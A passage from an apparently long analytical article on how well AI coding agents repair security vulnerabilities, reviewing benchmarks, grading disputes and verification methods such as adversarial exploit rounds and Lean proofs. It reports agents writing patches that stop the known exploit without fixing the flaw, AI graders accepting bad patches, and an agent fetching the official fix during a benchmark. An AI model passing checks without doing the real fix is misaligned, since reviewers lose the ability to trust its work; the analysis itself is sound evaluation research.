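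There is some evidence that review can be quick. Xint, which offers automated repair and also wants people to review every change, says of its own product that it often cuts the work from days or weeks to under 30 minutes of human time per fix, including checks on the finished patch. Zhang and colleagues spent a person-week checking Claude Code's patches, or about 45 minutes for each of the 53 that had passed the automatic checks. Neither figure includes how long the same people would have taken to write the fixes, and 1Password didn't measure this either. The claim is therefore plausible for fixes where most of the work is understanding unfamiliar code, but nobody has shown that it holds for complex fixes in general.

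### Trail of Bits' objections

Trail of Bits replied on 15 September 2026 with a post titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler, the company objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, others prohibited testing, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest available.

The objection to the wrong fixes is partly right. Real bug reports and scanner results contain mistakes, so testing how agents respond to them is useful. But nobody knows how often developers give agents confident but wrong instructions, and an average over nine invented prompts can't measure this.

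The ban on testing is harder to justify as representative of normal use, because agents usually edit code and rerun it repeatedly. Under the ban, the agent has to write a patch just from reading the code.

The default settings are realistic for everyday work, but less so for a critical flaw in the Linux kernel. Each attempt cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 at medium effort and $2.81 with Opus 4.8 at high effort, so a team with an urgent vulnerability could easily afford to spend more. CyberScoop also noted that 1Password had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, newer models that their developers said were much better at security work.

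Trail of Bits also went through the published patches and found that 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. It left out attempts that seemed to have used the maintainers' fix. It said 86% is far too generous as a success rate, because a patch that blocks one exploit may not fully fix the vulnerability.

This count fits the first premise of the argument for expert review quite well. In 1Password's grading, about 48% of patches closed the original vulnerability, including those that caused another problem. If both figures are roughly right, more than a third of the patches stopped the known attack but left the vulnerability open. The comparison is loose because Trail of Bits' count covers only about half of the patches that 1Password graded.

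### The graders and the missing human baseline

In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, Davi Ottenheimer objected that the models under test had graded their own patches and each other's, so a mistake that both models tend to make could go unnoticed. The paper reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. If the researchers mostly reviewed patches on which the two models disagreed, the agreement rate may be higher for the other patches.

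The reference fix for Copy Fail was also wrong. It was the Linux maintainers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error that they corrected in the next commit. The graders had only the first version, so they tended to accept patches with the same error. Mierczuk and colleagues later found the error in 248 patches, and the graders had caught it in 24 of them.

The graders made a different mistake with Chrome. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the flaw into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. The graders accepted many of these as clean.

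Ottenheimer concludes that the published figures are false and accuses 1Password of disinformation. There is little evidence of intent to deceive, since the researchers described these problems in their own paper, but he is right that they should have reported the problems next to the headline numbers. Both mistakes made the agents look better than they were. If the graders had accepted all 224 misgraded Copy Fail patches as clean, correcting them would lower the clean rate by 3.7 percentage points, to about 22%. Other grading errors may have made the agents look worse, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 26%.

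Ottenheimer's other main objection is that 1Password gives no success rate for human programmers. He notes that both human fixes described in the paper, for Linux and for the web server freenginx, had defects. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an expert who knows the code can also write a faulty fix.

Without a human baseline, it is hard to say whether 26% is much worse than a developer would do on the same six vulnerabilities with the same misleading prompts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how a baseline can change the way a result looks. It found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that passed a benchmark's tests, but human-written patches scored only 68% under the same grading. METR studied functional bugs, so its numbers don't carry over to security fixes.

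Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticised FLAWED's scholarship. FLAWED claims there is "very little prior work" on its subject and cites 19 sources, most of them company blog posts. It leaves out Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), which had already measured how often AI patches stop a crash without properly fixing the flaw. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, had also compared the security of AI patches and developers' patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues. Hussain adds that FLAWED uses "peer review" to mean comments from three people in the industry. These faults are good reasons to read FLAWED carefully, but they don't change the patches themselves, which anyone can download and check.

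Most of the people in this dispute have something at stake. 1Password sells security products, including one that controls what AI agents can access, and this was the first paper from its research unit. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet and had committed its entire security research organisation to it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. 1Password's paper used two patches from that project as examples of what can go wrong. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, and she says it was the most recent former employer of all three of the paper's authors.

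OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on expert review than the argument suggests. OpenAI described Patch the Planet as combining its models with "expert human review". Anthropic told 1Password that domain experts should remain the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". It also recommended that teams verify patches by running the code as well as reading it.

### 1Password's revision

1Password updated the paper and its blog post on 26 October 2026. The research unit's headline in August was "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review". The post's new title is about how the quality of information affects patches for "complex, novel vulnerabilities", and the paper's title is now limited to the same kind of vulnerability. These changes address a complaint, also recorded by Wheeler, that news reports had often left out the word "complex".

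The main figures stayed the same. 1Password says it meant the first phase to reflect conditions developers plausibly face, including default settings, limited budgets and wrong information. It accepts that these conditions may have held the agents back, and suggests next testing whether stronger verification leads to better patches. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, along with the software that generated and graded them. The revised post still has no human baseline and doesn't mention the 65.9% agreement rate.

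The revised post also changes the researchers' hypothesis without explanation. In the August paper, Mierczuk and colleagues wrote that they had expected the models to fail, or to add new vulnerabilities, more than 30% of the time. The post gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67%. The results support the paper's prediction and contradict the post's.

### How much the prompts matter

The published figures make it possible to check how far the 26% depends on the misleading prompts:

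| Information in the prompt | Clean fixes |
|---|---|
| Carefully checked and correct | 31% |
| No guidance on how to fix the flaw | 24.7% |
| Wrong cause or wrong direction for the fix | 15% |
| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% |
| All prompts together | 26.0% |

The first and third rows come from 1Password and the second and fourth from Yamashita. The groups may overlap. If every prompt was either correct or misleading, an average of 26% implies that about two-thirds of the patches came from correct prompts, and excluding the patches from misleading prompts would raise the clean rate by only five percentage points. Agents that received no advice about the fix did about as well as the overall average.

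So the bad prompts don't explain most of the low success rate on these six vulnerabilities. They could matter more by another measure, because Ottenheimer quotes fix rates of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% is about twice 1Password's 31%, possibly because it includes patches that fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour. On either measure, wrong guidance lowers the rate so much that grading errors are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

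The exact percentages are much less certain. They depend on the graders, the default settings and the ban on testing in some prompts, and they come from only six vulnerabilities with very different success rates. Generating a thousand patches for each vulnerability gives a good estimate of how these models do on that one, but little evidence of how they would do on others. The results also don't cover simple flaws that can be fixed by changing a line or two in one place, which Wheeler thinks AI can be especially good at fixing.

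The claim that agents often write convincing but incomplete fixes for complex vulnerabilities is better supported, because Team Atlanta found the same problem with different software and manual review. That is a good reason to check every patch, but 1Password did not test whether the checker has to be an expert. The 248 bad Copy Fail patches are mixed evidence on that question. Both AI graders missed nearly all of them, and the researchers then found them by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected Linux fix. A program could do that comparison, but only after the kernel's maintainers had noticed the mistake.

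## The view that trust should rest on independent checks

Some researchers think the checks an agent's patch has passed matter more than who reviews it. In their view, a project can trust a patch, whether an agent or a person wrote it, if it passes checks that its author could neither see nor change.

One argument for this view is that people's fixes are often incomplete too. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) collected 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects and wrote exploits for them by hand. For 40 of them, at least one exploit still worked after the project's official fix. Some of these gaps may be harmless because attackers can't reach them, but projects later closed at least 14, typically about two years after the first fix.

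### Using the same evidence twice

Repair agents often test a patch with the same proof of concept they used to write it, which Iranmanesh and colleagues call the oracle-reuse problem. Passing this test is weak evidence that the patch works, because the agent has already fitted the patch to that input.

LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, tests each patch against a single crashing input. It reported patches for 30 of 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities, but only 10 of those patches blocked every hand-written exploit that the official fix blocks.

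### A path check that failed for nine years

The Java library plexus-utils, which the build tool Maven relies on, can unpack archives. An attacker can name a file in an archive `../escape.txt`, where `..` means the folder above, so that it lands outside the folder the user chose. In 2016 the project added a check that each file's full path starts with the path of the target folder. Slightly simplified, the 2016 check and its 2025 replacement look like this:

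```java
// 2016
if (!filePath.startsWith(dirPath)) reject();

// 2025
if (!filePath.startsWith(dirPath + File.separator)
        && !filePath.equals(dirPath)) reject();
```

The 2016 check compares characters and ignores where folder names end:

```text
target folder             /tmp/x/target
../escape.txt         ->  /tmp/x/escape.txt       rejected
../target_EVIL/f      ->  /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f    accepted
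```

The second file is outside the target folder, but its path starts with the same characters. The 2025 version adds a slash to the end of the folder's path, so `target_EVIL` no longer matches. It also resolves links and `..` in both paths before comparing them. The gap lasted nine and a half years and eventually received its own CVE number.

Rerunning the original attack could not have revealed this gap, because the 2016 check stopped `../escape.txt`. To find the gap, someone had to study that check and look for bad paths it would accept.

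### Treating each patch as a new target

P2Patch automates this search. One agent attacks the program, another fixes it, and an ordinary program runs the exploits and decides which of them worked:

```text
1  The attacker writes a proof of concept that works on the original program.
2  The fixer edits the code until the proof of concept fails.
3  The attacker looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program.
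4  If an exploit works, the fixer must block it too. Return to step 3, up to four rounds in all.
5  The referee program reruns every exploit found so far, then the project's tests.
6  Two people review the patch.
7  Held-out exploits score the final patch.
```

The agents start with a description of the suspected flaw and its location in the code. They do not get the CVE number, the official fix or the held-out exploits, and they cannot search the web. The referee undoes any change the fixer makes to the exploits and any change the attacker makes to the product's code. It records a failed build or a timeout as inconclusive, because otherwise a patch that broke the program would seem to have stopped the attack.

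The researchers wrote two sets of held-out exploits, one of 324 that the official fixes block and one of 66 that still work after those fixes. They compared P2Patch with a single-pass agent that had the same description but no proof of concept and no attacker. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker found a new working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. It found 68 in total. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat the 41% as an upper bound, since they did not check whether each new exploit took a really different route. The final patches did better on the held-out exploits:

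| | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits blocked, of those the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Exploits blocked, of those the official fix misses | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

The percentages are averages across vulnerabilities, counting any that ended without an accepted patch as zero. On the first set, P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on 3 and the same on 81. The attack rounds produced over half of the gain on the first set and three-quarters of it on the second. The rest came from giving the fixer a working proof of concept, but this effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

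The attack rounds were not needed for plexus-utils, because the single-pass agent had also blocked the `target_EVIL` path. The example shows how a check can fail, but the evidence that attacking patches helps comes from the other vulnerabilities.

### When the attacker finds nothing

P2Patch's results also show that failing to find a way around a patch does not prove the patch is complete. In hutool, another Java library, the attacker found no way around P2Patch's patch, but four of the five held-out exploits still worked. The single-pass agent's patch blocked four of the five. P2Patch's fixer concentrated on the one attack route in its proof of concept, while the single-pass agent worked from the description and blocked more routes.

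In Apache Commons IO, the attacker found a second exploit and the fixer blocked it, but the final patch still blocked none of the four held-out exploits. Overall, 22 of P2Patch's 98 accepted patches failed to block at least one exploit that the official fix blocks. All 22 had withstood the attacker and passed the project's tests and human review.

The attacker and the fixer may also share blind spots. Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, but each model played both parts. A model that hasn't learned a kind of attack will probably neither defend against it nor try it. Using a different model as the attacker might help, but the experiment did not test that.

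P2Patch also relies on human reviewers. They rejected 26 of the 92 GPT-5.6-luna patches that had passed the automatic checks, but only one of Haiku's. The reviewers did not know which model had written each patch, so this is fairly good evidence that the automatic checks can miss many bad patches from some models.

The held-out exploits are the most independent part of the experiment but would also be the hardest to reproduce in practice. The researchers used each official fix to sort their exploits into the two sets, but a project repairing a new flaw has no official fix yet. The project would need another person or agent to write exploits and hide them from the fixer.

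### Finding the root cause before editing

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes Kumushi, a system that tries to improve the patch itself. It gives the agent a list of up to 20 functions that probably contain or affect the root cause. To make the list, Kumushi fuzzes the program for 12 hours, starting from the crashing input, and records which functions run before each related crash. It also traces which functions handle the same data as the code that crashed.

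Functions rank higher if different kinds of evidence point to them. Suppose a program uses memory after releasing it. If the calls in progress at the crash give a function a score of 0.85, and the records of when the program reserved and released the memory give it 0.95, the combined score is:

```text
1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.95) = 0.9925
```

The researchers compared Kumushi with OpenAI's Codex on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities, using GPT-5.2 for both. They reran the proof of concept and the project's tests, then fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours. Kumushi's patches passed for 85.4% of the vulnerabilities and Codex's for 86.0%.

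Graduate students with security research experience then compared the patches without knowing which tool had written them. Of the 144 vulnerabilities for which both tools had a passing patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 and Codex's for 39, and rated the two equal for 37. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Kumushi cost $4.02 per vulnerability and Codex $0.86.

This comparison is evidence against relying on automatic checks alone. Codex never saw the fuzzing inputs, so fuzzing was an independent check on its patches. Even so, the raters judged that 34 of Codex's 153 passing patches (22%) only treated a symptom. For Kumushi the figure was 23 of 152 (15%). The raters did not always agree, so the exact shares are uncertain.

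Kumushi's list can also miss the cause. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one without updating a jump that pointed past it. The program then read from the middle of an instruction and crashed much later. The faulty function was not on the list, and Kumushi's agent only added a check where the program crashed. Codex wrote its own tool to decode the instructions, found that the jump was off by one byte and fixed the compiler.

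### Several agents and second opinions

Another approach is to run several agents and compare their patches. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Team Atlanta used to do this in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The system, PatchIsland, keeps the first patch that passes its checks, without holding a vote. It then tests that patch on the crashes that led to earlier patches. If the new patch stops all the crashes that led to an earlier patch, the system groups the two as fixes for the same flaw.

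Using different agents made the system more reliable, because one could continue when another failed to start or reached its usage limit. It did less to increase the number of repairs. In a later test on 92 vulnerabilities from the competition, the two best agents each produced passing patches for 84 within five tries, and all five agents together did so for 87.

The quality of the tests seems to have mattered more. In the final, the organisers accepted 31 of PatchIsland's 42 patches. Kim and colleagues found that 1 of the 28 patches for planted vulnerabilities was wrong, compared with 10 of the 14 for unplanned ones. One of the wrong patches caught the error in a Java program and returned nothing. The researchers attribute the higher failure rate to a lack of suitable tests for the unplanned vulnerabilities. This is plausible, although those vulnerabilities may also have been harder to fix.

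A second agent that only reads the patch appears to be a weak check. *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching* (Liu and Xie, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared a single agent with a staged workflow in which one agent analysed the flaw, another wrote the patch, and a third reviewed it and could send it back once. Both setups used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and neither had a working exploit or saw the benchmark's tests.

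The workflow fixed 78 of 230 vulnerabilities, and the single agent fixed 73 for about two-thirds of the workflow's price. Both fixed 66 of them, the workflow alone fixed 12, and the single agent alone fixed 7. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would happen by chance about 36% of the time.

The thesis also makes it possible to work out how well the reviewing agent judged the first patches:

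| First patch | Number | Sent back by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the benchmark's tests | 154 | 39 (25%) |
| Passed the benchmark's tests | 76 | 7 (9%) |

The reviewer missed three-quarters of the failing patches. Sending patches back turned 3 failures into successes and 1 success into a failure. Some of the failing patches may have been reasonable fixes, because the benchmark's tests sometimes expected a particular design. In a separate run without the reviewer, the fixer was asked to check its own work more carefully and produced 73 successes, compared with 76 for the workflow's first patches.

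These results fit the argument about evidence quite well. Liu and Xie's reviewer worked from the same code and vulnerability description as the fixer, whereas P2Patch's attacker could show that a patch had failed by running its exploits.

### Proving that faster code gives the same answers

For changes that should only make code faster, there is a stronger check than testing. An agent can try to prove that the new code gives the same output as the old code for every input:

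```text
for every x:   fast(x) = old(x)
```

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the faster code and the proof. They used Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The old code defines the correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a separate specification. The agent can also safely see the inputs used for timing, because even if it tunes the code to run fast on them, the proof still has to cover every other input.

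A proof attempt would fail for `common_fast`, the Python function from the first section, because it raises an error on some entries that the old function could handle. The researchers describe a way to keep such a speed-up by using the new code only where it is known to be equivalent:

```python
def common_guarded(a, b):
    if all(type(x) is int for x in a + b):
        return common_fast(a, b)       # same output for whole numbers
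    return common(a, b)                # old code for everything else
```

The guard takes time on every call, which could cancel out the gain on short lists.

Agents produced faster versions, proved correct, of 156 of 189 small Lean functions. The median speed-up was only 1.12 times, although some rewrites replaced a slow algorithm with a much better one.

Very few real applications are written in Lean, so the researchers had agents translate 17 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. They tested each translation by comparing its outputs with those of the original. The agents then wrote 92 proved rewrites, which made 47 of 51 typical uses of the programs faster. The average speed-up over the Lean translation was 1.12 times. Only 15 of the 92 rewritten functions were faster than the original code, so the method would be of little help to someone who wants to speed up an existing C program. The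 proofs also don't cover reading and writing files, network traffic or calls to code in other languages.

The approach in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) works for C code. Agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, into Lean and added new optimisations with their own proofs. One optimisation copies the body of a loop several times so that the compiler can simplify successive iterations together. A proof of this kind covers every program the compiler accepts. However, a compiler can apply only the types of change built into it, so it can't invent a better algorithm for a particular program as an agent can.

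Proving an optimisation correct for all programs is hard. It takes less work to have the compiler produce a certificate each time it runs and have a separate program check it. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), an agent built certificate-producing optimisations from the initial prompts but needed several more sessions to produce full proofs.

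Strict checks may also encourage caution. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained under formal checks to make programs delay calculations until they need the results. It usually made no more changes than Wyvern, an existing tool, and the average running time was nearly twice as long as with Wyvern.

A model's written explanation is no substitute for a checked proof. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether two versions of a program that draws a fractal were equivalent. It correctly said yes, but its argument wrongly assumed that a variable had the same value in both versions at the start of each pass through a loop. In one run, the variable was 0 in one version and 5 in the other. With feedback from an automatic checker, Opus wrote a valid proof.

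Across five models and 200 pairs of programs, this feedback raised the share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to 80%. The programs were in two small languages designed for the test, so the rates for ordinary software could be quite different.

Even a valid proof covers only the behaviour it describes. A faster comparison of secret tokens could be proved to give the same outputs as the original and still bring back the timing leak described in the first section. This kind of proof also doesn't work for most security fixes as it stands, because a fix has to change what the program does with an attacker's input. Someone would first have to specify which inputs the program should handle differently, and how.

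## Do security fixes remove the flaw or only the known attack?

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on fixing known memory errors in real C and C++ projects. The best agent succeeded on 34.0% of them. About a year later, *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger version of SEC-bench, and the agent passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks.

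In Team Atlanta's manual review, about a fifth of the best agent's passing patches were wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the SEC-bench result, which, taken at face value, means agents can repair nearly every memory error that comes with a crashing input. SEC-bench's pass rule probably explains much of the difference. A patch passes if it compiles and the original proof of concept no longer triggers the sanitizer, and nobody runs the project's tests or tries a second attack. SEC-bench also has the oracle-reuse problem, because the agent has the same proof of concept while it works.

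### A crash far from its cause

One SEC-bench task comes from mruby, a small version of Ruby. mruby compiles a program to bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and then runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function in separate slots. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and passes the array in one slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which layout the compiler used.

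When a Ruby program assigns to part of a string, the call can carry a keyword argument and the assigned value on top of its ordinary arguments. These take up two slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. It waited for 14:

```text
13 ordinary + 1 keyword + 1 assigned value = 15 arguments

compiler           leaves them unpacked, because 13 is less than 14
virtual machine    counts 15, expects an array, and reads the first argument as one
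```

If the first argument is a number, the virtual machine treats it as the address of an array and reads memory it shouldn't. The sanitizer's report lists only functions in the virtual machine, because the compiler has already finished by then. Simplified, the developers' fix and Codex's fix look like this:

```c
/* developers, in the compiler */
if (ordinary == 13) pack_into_array();      /* was 14 */

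/* Codex, in the virtual machine */
if (is_array(args[0])) unpack(args[0]);     /* was: unpack without checking */
```

Codex's patch stops the reported crash, so it passes. But other functions in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. Many patches in 1Password's study had the same weakness. The check in Codex's patch also wrongly succeeds if the first argument is an array, and the virtual machine then uses the contents of that array as the full list of arguments. The program continues with the wrong data, and no sanitizer reports an error.

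Codex edited a function on the crash's stack trace in 81% of its SEC-bench patches. This is often the right place, but in 92 of the 300 tasks the developers had fixed the flaw somewhere else, and Codex still edited a function on the stack trace in 64% of those. Some of these patches may be good, since a flaw can have more than one correct fix, but this suggests that agents often patch where the program crashes without finding out why.

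### How PatchBench tests a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to test this directly. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, all based on old vulnerabilities whose real fix lies outside the functions on the stack trace. They also compared the calls in progress when the program first reached the place of the fix with the calls in progress at the crash, and kept only vulnerabilities where the two lists had little in common:

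```text
functions on both lists / functions on either list  ≤  1/2
```

To stop agents from reusing published fixes, the researchers moved each flaw into the newest version of the project where it would still work. They then rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old fix no longer applied.

They also checked every reference patch by hand, because some commits that a public dataset labels as security fixes don't fix anything. In Skia, a graphics library, one such commit deleted a setting that changed the format of the fuzzer's input. The old crashing file no longer triggered the crash, but the overflow was still there.

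To test an agent's patch, the researchers generated new inputs by fuzzing the vulnerable program. One fuzzer followed the path of the original proof of concept and then branched off. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing. They ran every input on the vulnerable program and on a version with the reference patch, and sorted the results:

```text
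crashes only the vulnerable program   ->  attack variant

must not crash the agent's version

crashes neither program               ->  benign input

agent's version must give the same

output as the reference version
```

The agent's version also had to avoid new sanitizer errors on the benign inputs and pass every unit test that the reference version passes. The agents had the original proof of concept and the crash report, but no web access. These are the results for 6 of the 11 configurations:

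| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped every variant | Kept the right behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's competition system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
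| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

All 11 configurations failed on the same 67 tasks. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only raised Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%, so money wasn't the main obstacle.

Codex's percentages translate into these counts:

```text
213 tasks
207 patches stopped the original crash
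    33 of these still crashed on a variant
    48 stopped every variant but failed a behaviour check
   126 passed everything
```

About one in six of the patches that stopped the known attack failed against a close variant of it. The 48 behaviour failures are harder to interpret, because a patch might remove the flaw but damage something else, or it might leave the flaw in place in a form that no longer crashes, as in mruby. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the comparison of outputs. None properly fixed the vulnerability. In 15 cases Codex changed code downstream but didn't fix the cause, and in 3 it blocked valid inputs.

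Other agents made similar mistakes. In assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop skipped some faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed how many faces the function returned. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Trail of Bits' competition system Buttercup stopped an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted details of encrypted connections.

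The 59.2% covers only flaws with a distant cause, the only kind in PatchBench. These made up less than a third of SEC-bench, and Codex's rate for ordinary memory errors is probably higher. However, PatchBench's checks miss some bad patches. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause unfixed, which would lower the rate to about 55%.

PatchBench also shows progress that SEC-bench's rule would miss. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the agent program OpenHands raised the share of original crashes stopped only from 96.2% to 98.1%, but it raised the share of tasks solved by 16 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the share of tasks solved is probably higher now.

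### The maintainers' own tests

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) found a similar gap on less selective tasks. The study covered 112 security-related bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. The agent could not see the tests that maintainers had added with each real fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs, but its patches passed the maintainers' tests for only 60.7%.

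One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of numbers or letters. It crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because PHP mistook the empty array for a string. A patch can prevent the crash by raising an error unless both values are strings. PHP's existing tests still pass, but `range(9.9, '0')` now raises an error even though PHP is supposed to convert the `'0'` to a number. The maintainers' new test checks this call.

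The PHP patch does remove the unsafe memory access, so failing a maintainer's test doesn't always mean the flaw remains. The 60.7% figure is better evidence about how often agents write the fix a maintainer wanted than about how often they leave a program vulnerable.

The same study shows what happens when an agent can see the test that will judge it. Using the older Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 62 bugs in Go, Le and colleagues compared runs with and without the proof of concept:

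| | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did not have the proof of concept | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Agent had the proof of concept | 95.2% | 48.4% |

The proof of concept was readable Go code, so the agent could see which function to fix and how an attacker would call it. Providing it raised the first score by 26 points and the second by less than 7, so most of the improvement was in blocking the proof of concept itself. In C and C++, where the proof of concept was usually an unreadable binary file, providing it changed neither score.

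### Did the agents remember the published fixes?

SEC-bench's vulnerabilities are public, and so are their fixes, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To measure this, Shen and colleagues devised a similarity score called DiffBLEU, which compares an agent's patch with the developers' patch:

```text
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc)      + 0.3 × BLEUw(Δr, Δc)
         + 0.2 × Match_ast(Cr, Cc) + 0.2 × Match_df(Cr, Cc)

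Δr, Δc   the developers' patch and the agent's patch
Cr, Cc   the relevant code around each patch
```

BLEU measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share. BLEUw does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `while`. The third term compares the structure of the surrounding code, and the fourth compares how values pass from one variable to another. Before comparing the patches, the method removes comments, replaces specific numbers and text with placeholders, and separates added lines from deleted ones.

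A patch counts as "memorized" if it scores above 0.75. For example, a patch that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on the four terms gets 0.80 overall, so it counts as memorized. Three researchers set the threshold by judging the similarity of 100 pairs of patches, then tested it on another 100 pairs. There were no false positives, and the researchers had judged only 1.1% of the pairs below the threshold to be similar.

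They then compared models working alone with agents that used the same models. A model working alone saw the code that the developers had changed and wrote a patch without running anything. An agent had the whole repository and could test its work.

| Model | Flagged when working alone | Flagged when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
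| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the code, which helps the model recall the fix. But there is a simpler explanation for at least some of the matches. Many memory errors need a bounds check, and there are only a few sensible ways to write one:

```c
if (index >= length) return ERROR;
```

Two programmers who had never seen each other's work could easily write this line in the same place. In the researchers' main example, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex could have remembered the developers' fix or solved the same simple problem independently. It added the same check at the same point and returned the same value, but it worded the error message differently and changed a loop that the developers had left alone. The threshold test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers judged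 whether two patches were similar, and either explanation could produce similar patches.

The difference between 11% and 25% doesn't settle the question either. An agent can read how the rest of the project handles errors and can test its patch, so it may be more likely to write the normal fix without remembering it. Knowing where to edit can't explain the difference, because the models working alone were shown the right code and the agents had to find it.

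On PatchBench, the flagged share fell to between 0.0% and 1.4%. Rewriting the code may have prevented recall, but PatchBench's tasks are also harder, and about 40% of the patches changed a completely different place from the reference patch, which lowers similarity whatever the cause. A cleaner test would compare the same SEC-bench vulnerabilities with and without the rewriting. Another would use simple flaws that were still unfixed when the model's training ended. If about a quarter of the patches for those flaws still matched the developers' later fixes, the matches could be explained without recall.

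Recall can't be the main reason for the 97.3% score on SEC-bench. On PatchBench, Codex stopped 97.2% of the original crashes, and none of its patches was flagged. Codex can evidently stop crashes it has never seen before, and a patch has to do little else to pass SEC-bench.

Agents can also copy a fix they haven't memorised. In one of Le and colleagues' trials, Claude Code had web access and fetched the official fix within its first four actions. In another, it searched the project's history for an earlier version of the same bug and followed the fix for that version almost line by line. A human developer would reasonably do the same, but the resulting score is weak evidence that the agent could fix a new flaw.

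### Flaws that don't cause a crash

PatchBench covers only memory errors in C and C++, where a sanitizer can detect an attack. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 types of weakness in eight languages, including missing access checks, weak cryptography and leaked secrets. Its tasks use real open-source projects with newly inserted flaws. The agent gets the code and a description of the threats to defend against, but no crash report, proof of concept or indication of the flaw's location.

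This makes the work harder in one respect. If a file server lets users request files outside the shared folder, for example, the agent has to find every function that builds a path from a user's request. To pass, its fix must block the researchers' hidden attacks and keep the program's existing features working.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of the time on a single attempt, and at least one of its four attempts passed on 79.2% of the 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 64.2% and 72.8% on the same two measures. There were only 20 tasks that all eleven agents failed. These results are some of the best evidence that agents can already do the work, because they had to find the flaws as well as fix them. The 79.2% figure is less useful in practice, because a team would still need a reliable way to pick a good patch from the four.

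The hardest flaws to fix were in authentication and in deciding which requests to trust. The best agent in each of those categories passed less than 60% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the best agent on cryptography and secrets. This is roughly consistent with flaws being harder to fix when the correct rule depends on what the developers intended.

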